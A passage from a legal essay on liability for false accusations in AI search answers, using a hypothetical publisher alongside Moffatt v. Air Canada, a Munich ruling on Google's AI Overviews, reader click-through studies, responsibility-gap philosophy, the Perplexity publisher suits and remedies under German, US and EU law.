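In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. It answered that he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the airline's website, which correctly stated that Air Canada didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt followed the chatbot's advice, and Air Canada refused him the reduction.

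The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, found that Air Canada had been negligent when its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline argued that he could have found the right information through the link in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot.

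The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it isn't about defamation. Moffatt was also entitled to assume that an airline knows its own fares, whereas a search user has less reason to think that Google knows the legal history of a small publisher. But Alder Press is in a better position than Moffatt in one respect. He could have protected himself by opening the link, while Alder Press depends on strangers to do so and never saw the warning or agreed to anything.

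### How often readers open the links

The Munich judges cited other court decisions to support their view of readers, but no research on how people use AI Overview. PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted* connects the ruling with a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary.

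| What users did on the results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked on a link in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

If 1,000 people saw the answer about Alder Press and behaved like this, about ten would open one of its two links, and perhaps five would see Page B, the warning about Alder Register.

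Google objected that Pew's method was flawed and its searches unrepresentative. The comparison between the two columns has a weakness, because summaries appear more often for questions, which people may be able to settle without opening a page anyway. The 1% figure involves no comparison, so this doesn't affect it. But it is an average over all kinds of searches, and someone about to spend money might check more carefully than someone settling an argument about a film. Even if people checked accusations twenty times as often, four out of five would not open a link. Browsing records also can't show what people believed, so some of those who didn't click may have disbelieved the summary and left.

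People report checking much more often than Pew observed. In a 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in six countries, about a third of those who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked the links. About half said they trusted the answers. The two studies differ in countries and questions, so the gap is at best a rough measure of exaggeration, but it suggests that operators shouldn't rely on surveys to prove that readers check.

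None of this decides the legal question by itself. The "reasonable reader" is a legal standard, and a court could hold that a reasonable person checks an accusation even if most people don't. But in its *Keene* brief, Google made a factual claim about what ordinary users would believe, and the evidence so far doesn't support it.

### Whether links make an answer more convincing

Links may even weaken the defence by making readers more confident in an answer they then don't check. *Search Arena* (2025), by Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, collected over 24,000 conversations in which people asked two AI search systems a question and saw both answers. People voted for the answer they preferred in about 12,000 of these conversations. They tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims.

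Voting for an answer isn't quite the same as trusting it, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), by Yifan Ding and colleagues, measured trust directly. In its experiment, participants asked a chatbot questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. They reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who opened the citations reported less trust. What they found may have put them off, or they may have opened the links because they were already suspicious.

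The third premise, that readers can check an answer, may therefore undermine the conclusion. Only a few readers open a link and benefit from it, while its presence reassures many of the others.

### What opening a link can show

A reader can use a link to confirm a claim only if the linked page contains it. When a claim goes beyond the sources, a reader who checks them can at most notice that the support is missing. To notice this about the fine, they would have to read both pages in full. Even then, they may assume that the service found the fine somewhere else, and the claim has no link for them to open.

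Readers are more likely to make a mistake when checking the claim about phone calls, because someone in a hurry who opens Page B will find the bills for directory entries and may not notice that the name is different.

The Munich overviews show how a link can strengthen a mix-up. The law firm's warning never mentioned the publishers, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. But anyone who believed the second overview, which gave another firm's name as an alias of the shop, would have seen that name in the warning and taken the accusation as confirmed.

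### Which notices might work as a defence

A notice can be about AI in general, about one particular claim, or take the form of a link to a page that contradicts the claim:

| Notice | Example for the invented fine | What the reader learns without a click |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes." | Some answers are wrong |
| Warning beside the claim | "No source found for this fine." | This claim may be wrong |
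| Contradicting link | A link to an official register that lists no fine | Nothing about the error |

The general warning is the weakest of these for an ordinary search, because it applies equally to the late deliveries and the fine. It helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but OpenAI had also given much more specific warnings. *Moffatt* suggests that a link to a page contradicting the answer is not much better, at least when the same company provides both.

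A warning beside the claim has a better chance of shifting responsibility to the reader, since it changes what a sensible reader understands, but it would have to be as visible as the accusation. Even then, it might not be enough. "Alder Press was fined in 2023 (no source found)" still leaves readers suspicious of Alder Press, and an operator whose checker had found no source could have left the sentence out. Such a warning makes more sense when the sources disagree or when a page reports an unproven accusation.

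The warning in the later Munich overviews against confusing the two firms was more useful because it corrected the mistake instead of leaving readers to find it. A sentence explaining that Alder Register is a different company would help Alder Press more than any number of warnings about AI, provided that the false claim was also removed.

No court in these cases has ruled on an AI search answer with a clear warning next to the disputed sentence. The American judges haven't decided whether a general notice can ever be enough for an ordinary search user, and the Munich court saw no warning in the overview it considered. A notice might also matter more for damages than for an order to stop repeating the statement, because courts deciding damages may ask about fault and how many people believed it. The parties in *Keene* disagree about whether any warning appeared, so Alder Press should make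 sure its screenshot shows the whole page, including the small print below the answer.

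## Who answers for a statement that no one else made

No page reported that Alder Press was fined, and the law firm behind Page B never mentioned the company. If the operator weren't responsible either, Alder Press would face a damaging accusation and have nobody to sue over it. The Munich judges saw the same danger for the publishers behind Verlagshaus24 and treated it as a reason not to limit Google's duties.

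### The gap in protection

LG München I sets out the argument in paragraph 46 of its judgment. With its unstated last premise added, it runs:

1. An overview can contain a statement that none of the websites behind it made.
2. The injured party can't get an order against those websites, because they didn't make the statement.
3. If the operator had to act only on obvious violations, it could leave a false statement in place whenever exposing it took a thorough check.
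4. The injured party would then have no adequate protection.
5. The law of personality rights shouldn't leave such a gap.

The judges concluded that the limits for search results and autocomplete don't carry over to AI Overviews.

The second premise is strong for the invented connection with the other firms. It is weaker for the four claims that may have come from customer reviews, because the publishers could have complained to the review sites, although removing a review wouldn't necessarily have removed the overview.

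The third premise depends on what counts as obvious. Google said it couldn't know whether the publishers and the other firms were connected, but it could see that the law firm's warning mentioned neither publisher. The court could have kept the limit and treated a serious accusation that no source supports as an obvious violation, unless the operator finds support for it. That would have closed most of the gap with a smaller change to the law.

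The fifth premise needs a qualification because the law allows some gaps. The same judgment gave the publishers no remedy for damaging conclusions that the overview did not state but that readers might draw from it.

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that someone should provide a remedy. EU law requires each member state to have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified drivers, even though the body didn't cause the injuries. A fund for victims of invented accusations would likewise provide a remedy without making anyone responsible for the accusations. The Munich judges didn't need the argument to choose a defendant, since they had already attributed the overview to Google on other grounds. Explaining why the operator, rather than anyone else, should be responsible requires comparing the candidates.

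### What each candidate controls, knows and gains

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply. Who that is depends on who controls the risk and who knows about it. Who gains from the risk also matters, because it seems unfair to profit from a risk and leave its costs with others.

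| Candidate | Controls | Could know | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited site | Its own page | Whether the page is accurate, but not which answers use it | A few visits at most |
| The user | The question, and whether to repeat the answer | Usually little, which is why they ask | An answer |
| The model's developer | Training, and so the model's tendency to guess | How often the model adds things | Fees from operators |
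| The operator | Retrieval, prompt, checks and display | What the pages contain, and what complaints say | Users, and income from advertising or subscriptions |
| No one, so Alder Press bears the loss | Nothing in the answer | That it has never been fined | Nothing |

The law firm could make a mix-up less likely by writing "Alder Register" in every paragraph. But Page B is accurate, and a rule requiring this would make authors answer for misreadings by machines they don't run. If the page itself falsely accused Alder Press of something, its author would have made a statement that Alder Press could challenge directly.

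In copyright cases, Perplexity has argued that the user is responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) quotes its argument that infringing answers result from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity". Under American copyright law, it does matter whose deliberate act produced a copy. If a user requests the full text of a particular article, it makes some sense to hold the user responsible, because they chose what to copy. But someone who asks "Is Alder Press a scam?" didn't choose the claim about a 2023 fine, which they had never heard of. In the Munich case, users might not even have thought of the word "scam", since Google's autocomplete suggested it. Users do become responsible if they post the accusation elsewhere as fact.

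The operator has the most control. LG Berlin II said in the perfume case that a trademark order makes sense only against someone who can end the conduct and obey the order (paragraph 37). The judges thought Google didn't steer the content of its answers, but Google can block a sentence or show no overview for a query. They also found that Google made no direct profit from the answers, because nobody pays for the links in them (paragraph 53), but that finding concerned competition with a perfume seller. The perfume company had argued that the answers make Google's search engine more attractive, and that indirect gain seems enough for deciding who should bear the losses from errors.

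In *Moffatt*, the case about bereavement fares, the tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a "remarkable submission". A chatbot has no money to pay damages and can't be made to obey an order, so holding it responsible has the same effect as holding no one responsible.

One argument for leaving the loss with Alder Press is that it already knows it has never been fined, while the operator would have to investigate. But Alder Press can't act on that knowledge until it hears of the answer, and even then only the operator can change the text. Calabresi's test therefore suggests that Alder Press should report the error and the operator should stop it. Even before any complaint, the operator can most easily prevent accusations that have no source at all, because it can compare the answer with the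 pages.

### When another company built the model

Google trains the model and runs the search service. Many operators rent a model from another company, and Perplexity has offered its subscribers models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own. Suppose the Alder Press answer came from a small search service that rents its model.

The claim about phone calls would then be mainly the service's fault, since its software cut the firm's full name out of the extract. The claim about the fine came from what the model had learned in training, so the developer contributed to it. The service could still have caught that claim by checking it against the two pages. The developer may have processed the prompt on its own servers, but it didn't select the pages or decide what to show the user. If the service had downloaded an open model, the developer couldn't have altered that copy afterwards.

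The Munich court's premise that "only" Google can influence the algorithms wouldn't fit this arrangement, but the result might well be the same. Section 1004 covers everyone who causes a violation, even if there are several such people. The court called Google a "provider", and the EU AI Act's definition of that term also includes a company that has someone else develop an AI system and offers it under its own name.

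It seems best for Alder Press to bring its claim against the operator, and for the operator to recover money from the developer if the model fell short of what the contract promised. The two companies have the records needed to work out whose part of the system failed, and Alder Press has none of them. This works badly if the operator is insolvent or had to sign away its claims against a much larger developer. An injured party might then need a direct claim against the developer, and would have to show that the model's own tendencies caused the accusation.

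### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that any of these candidates is truly responsible. Andreas Matthias gave the classic argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), long before language models could answer questions:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour in advance, so either the maker or the person operating it has that control.
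3. A learning machine acquires its behaviour from experience. Its makers can't fully predict what it will do, and in a neural network they can't read off the rules it follows.
4. So nobody has enough control over some of the things it does.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. The invented fine fits his description, because no engineer chose the sentence or could have predicted that this answer would contain it.

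Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that nothing about the technology makes a responsibility gap inevitable. People decide how to design such systems, when to release them, and who has to answer for them. If nobody ends up responsible, it is because of those decisions, and people can make different ones while the technology is still developing.

The two disagree less about search answers than it seems. Matthias is right that an operator can't predict a particular sentence. But the operator can know that some share of its answers will contain claims without a source, and audits can estimate that share. Similarly, a restaurant owner is responsible for keeping the kitchen clean even though they can't predict which guest will fall ill. After a complaint, the operator can predict the particular error too.

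"Responsible" also has several meanings. Blame requires something like the control Matthias describes, but someone can have a duty to stop a harm without it. German law makes the same distinction by granting injunctions without fault. American law comes closer to Matthias when it requires public figures to prove what someone at the company knew. His argument has real force for the first accusation that a carefully built service invents. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that accusation, but it doesn't follow that Alder Press should pay for it.

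Johnson's reply is also limited, because it shows that people can avoid the gap but not that they have. The companies that write the contracts and design the products may prefer an arrangement in which nobody is responsible.

### Notice, careful design and strict liability

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Eugene Volokh proposed a way to fill the gap in American law. Once someone tells an AI company that its program is producing a specific false accusation, the company should have to prevent it or risk liability. The company would have to block the output, because a model has no stored text to take down as a website does.

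A company can easily block an accusation by filtering out a name, but this also blocks everything true about that person and about anyone else with the same name. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because the chatbot wrote that he had gone to prison for bribery. A filter on Alder Press's name would remove it from AI search. A filter that blocked the name only alongside mentions of fines and directory bills would do less damage but miss more rewordings of the accusation.

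The operator also has to judge the complaint. According to Pfitzer, the Aachen court thought this would have been easy in the case of the doctor whom AI Mode had confused with another professor. The judges wrote that if Google had put his objections to its own AI, it would have concluded that the statements were false. That is an odd test, since a model may agree with whatever complaint it reads. The court had better evidence in the doctor's sworn statement and its own knowledge that the criminal case concerned someone else.

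Notice cannot prevent the first false accusation, and it doesn't help victims who never find out. Volokh therefore also considered liability for negligent design, under which a company would be liable, as with defective products, if it had left out a reasonable precaution. His best example is checking quotations, because a program can match the words inside quotation marks against a source without judging their meaning. An operator that shows invented quotations without having run such a check would find it hard to defend itself. Checking paraphrases takes more work and produces false alarms, so a court would find it harder to decide how much of it is reasonable.

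In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley oppose blanket immunity for AI but find many obstacles to holding companies liable under existing American law. Liability often depends on technical details, so they urge courts to consider which designs a ruling will encourage. If the law protected only verbatim extracts, for instance, operators would have a reason to quote more and rewrite less.

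Strict liability would make the operator pay for every false accusation, however careful it had been. Alder Press wouldn't have to prove negligence, so it wouldn't need the operator's internal data. Suppose one in 10,000 answers about small firms contains an invented accusation that costs the firm $5,000 on average (both figures are hypothetical). The operator's expected cost is then 50 cents per answer. A checker that costs one cent per answer and catches 90% of the accusations would reduce the total to 6 cents, ignoring false alarms, so the operator would use it. But if each answer earns only 4 cents, the operator would stop answering questions about small firms, even if users would lose more than the firms gained.

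At the Munich hearing, Google said that liability would make AI in search impossible. The court noted that Google had offered nothing to support this (paragraph 44). The Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* already rules out defamation liability without fault in the United States, at least on matters of public concern.

The better approach seems to be to require operators to block a statement after notice and to hold them liable for omitting cheap precautions. This leaves some first-time victims without compensation, which is a real drawback, but it doesn't make not answering the operator's safest choice.

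### When the source is the victim

An invented claim can also harm the source. If the answer had read "According to the law firm, Alder Press bills businesses after phone calls", the firm would have appeared to accuse a company it had never mentioned. Alder Press might have complained to the firm first.

Several publishers are suing Perplexity over false credit of this kind, along with much larger copyright claims. The New York Times alleges that Perplexity's products make up content and display it beside the newspaper's trademarks. Britannica (2025) makes the same accusation. The Times also objects to answers that leave out parts of an article without disclosing it. Both publishers base these accusations on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which prohibits false designations of origin that are likely to confuse people about who produced, sponsored or approved something.

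Perplexity argues that naming a source doesn't suggest an affiliation with it, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*. That is convincing when the citation is accurate, since there is no other practical way to say where information came from, but much less convincing when the newspaper never published the information. Readers can be misled into believing that The New York Times reported something it didn't, even if they don't think it runs Perplexity. The claim depends on whether trademark law covers confusion about what a newspaper reported, which the courts have yet to test.

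CNN's lawsuit includes an allegation that avoids the problem. The law firm Knobbe Martens reports that, according to CNN, Perplexity's chatbot falsely named the network as a launch partner for Comet Plus, a paid bundle of news. The alleged statement is about affiliation itself, and Perplexity could have checked it without any web page because it knows who its partners are.

The cases are still at an early stage:

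| Plaintiff | Latest steps |
|---|---|
| Dow Jones and the New York Post (October 2024) | A New York court kept the case there in 2025 and ordered Perplexity to hand over more user logs in April 2026. |
| The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune (2025) | Perplexity moved to dismiss the amended complaints in April 2026. |
| CNN (2026) | Perplexity has asked the court to cut the case down. |

No court seems to have ruled on the claims about invented text as of early December 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) covers the first ruling on where to hear the Dow Jones case. In the Times and Tribune cases, Perplexity filed its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) on 17 April. It argued that tags naming the source don't infringe trademarks, according to Mealey's *Perplexity Says ‘Answers Engine’ Doesn’t Trample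 Trademark, Copyrights* (2026). Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* covers Perplexity's motion in the CNN case.

Publishers could also rely on older law about words falsely attributed to someone. In 1973, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an interview that a magazine had made up. In *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), the US Supreme Court recognised that a fabricated quotation can damage the reputation of the supposed speaker. The plaintiffs in both cases were individuals, but a newspaper's reputation depends even more than a person's on what people think it said.

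Judging by the lawsuits, an operator risks a copyright claim if it copies an article closely, and Britannica objects to paraphrases and summaries as well. But an operator that rewrites too freely may publish a claim of its own under someone else's name. "You can't copyright facts", a Perplexity spokesperson said in reply to CNN, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*. To avoid both problems, an operator can state a fact in its own words and credit the source correctly, but this protects it only if the source contains the fact.

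### Orders against text that changes

Even after identifying the right defendant, a court has to find a remedy that works on text that is new each time. The Munich court thought Google might repeat the statements even though the overview had changed, because Google hadn't signed a binding promise with a penalty and, by its own account, couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again (paragraph 83).

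The second reason is a good one, because a few searches can easily miss an accusation that appears only occasionally. If it appears in 2% of answers, 50 independent searches would have only a 64% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take 149 searches. About 20 of every 1,000 customers who asked would read it.

A ban on the exact wording would be nearly useless for the same reason. The Munich order lists the claims in general terms and refers to the overviews that contained them. Google objected that the request didn't specify the search terms, but the court found them unnecessary. German courts also extend an injunction to later statements that are the same in substance, so simply rewording a claim wouldn't get around it.

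If the accusation reappears after an injunction, a German court can fine the operator only if it was at fault. An operator that had built a sensible filter might escape a fine when one unusual rewording got past it, but an operator that had done nothing would not. In practice, the order therefore requires the operator to take reasonable steps against a known error, which is close to what Volokh proposed for American law.

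Google says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. If the errors are narrow, they should be easier to block, which weakens Google's objection to the injunction. The injunction is provisional. TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that ordinary proceedings must follow unless Google accepts it as a final settlement.

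American courts are more cautious about banning speech. Many now allow a narrow order against repeating a statement, but usually only after a final ruling that it is false and defamatory. A search service could repeat the statement for years before that ruling.

### Damages, correction and product liability

An injunction doesn't compensate Alder Press for customers it has already lost. Under section 824 of the German Civil Code, a company can claim damages for a false factual statement that harms its business if whoever made the statement should have known it was false. Alder Press would also have to show that customers left because of the answer, and the best evidence of who saw it is in the operator's logs. American plaintiffs can request such logs before trial. In the Dow Jones case, a judge ordered Perplexity to produce seven more months of user logs and rejected its argument that this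 was too much work, as Moreno (2026) reported in *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*. German civil procedure gives plaintiffs no equally broad right to the other side's records.

Individuals in the EU can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand that a company correct or erase false data about them. The Munich publishers couldn't use it because it protects only individuals. It does cover the Aachen doctor, though the court decided his case on personality rights.

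Correcting a model is harder than correcting a database. In 2025, the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his children. noyb argued that hiding such an output doesn't correct false information that may remain in the model. For ordinary search results, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022 that a person who wants a link removed has to provide evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and that the search engine doesn't have to investigate. If courts applied that rule to AI answers, they would bring back something like the limit to obvious violations that the Munich court rejected.

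The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't require fault and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, but it doesn't cover harm to reputation. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's aims, information isn't a product and purely financial loss isn't enough for a claim.

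| Remedy | Alder Press | An individual such as the Aachen doctor | Fault needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German injunction | Yes | Yes | No, except for a fine |
| German damages | Yes, for proven losses | Yes | Yes |
| Correction or erasure under the GDPR | No | Yes | No |
| New product liability rules | No | Not for reputation | No, but the product must be defective |

There is one possible exception for individuals, because the directive counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. Someone who became ill after a false accusation of murder might try to claim for the illness, but they would have to persuade a court that the defect was in the software and not merely in the information it produced. That distinction is hard to draw when the software's only output is text. A separate proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from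 AI, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.
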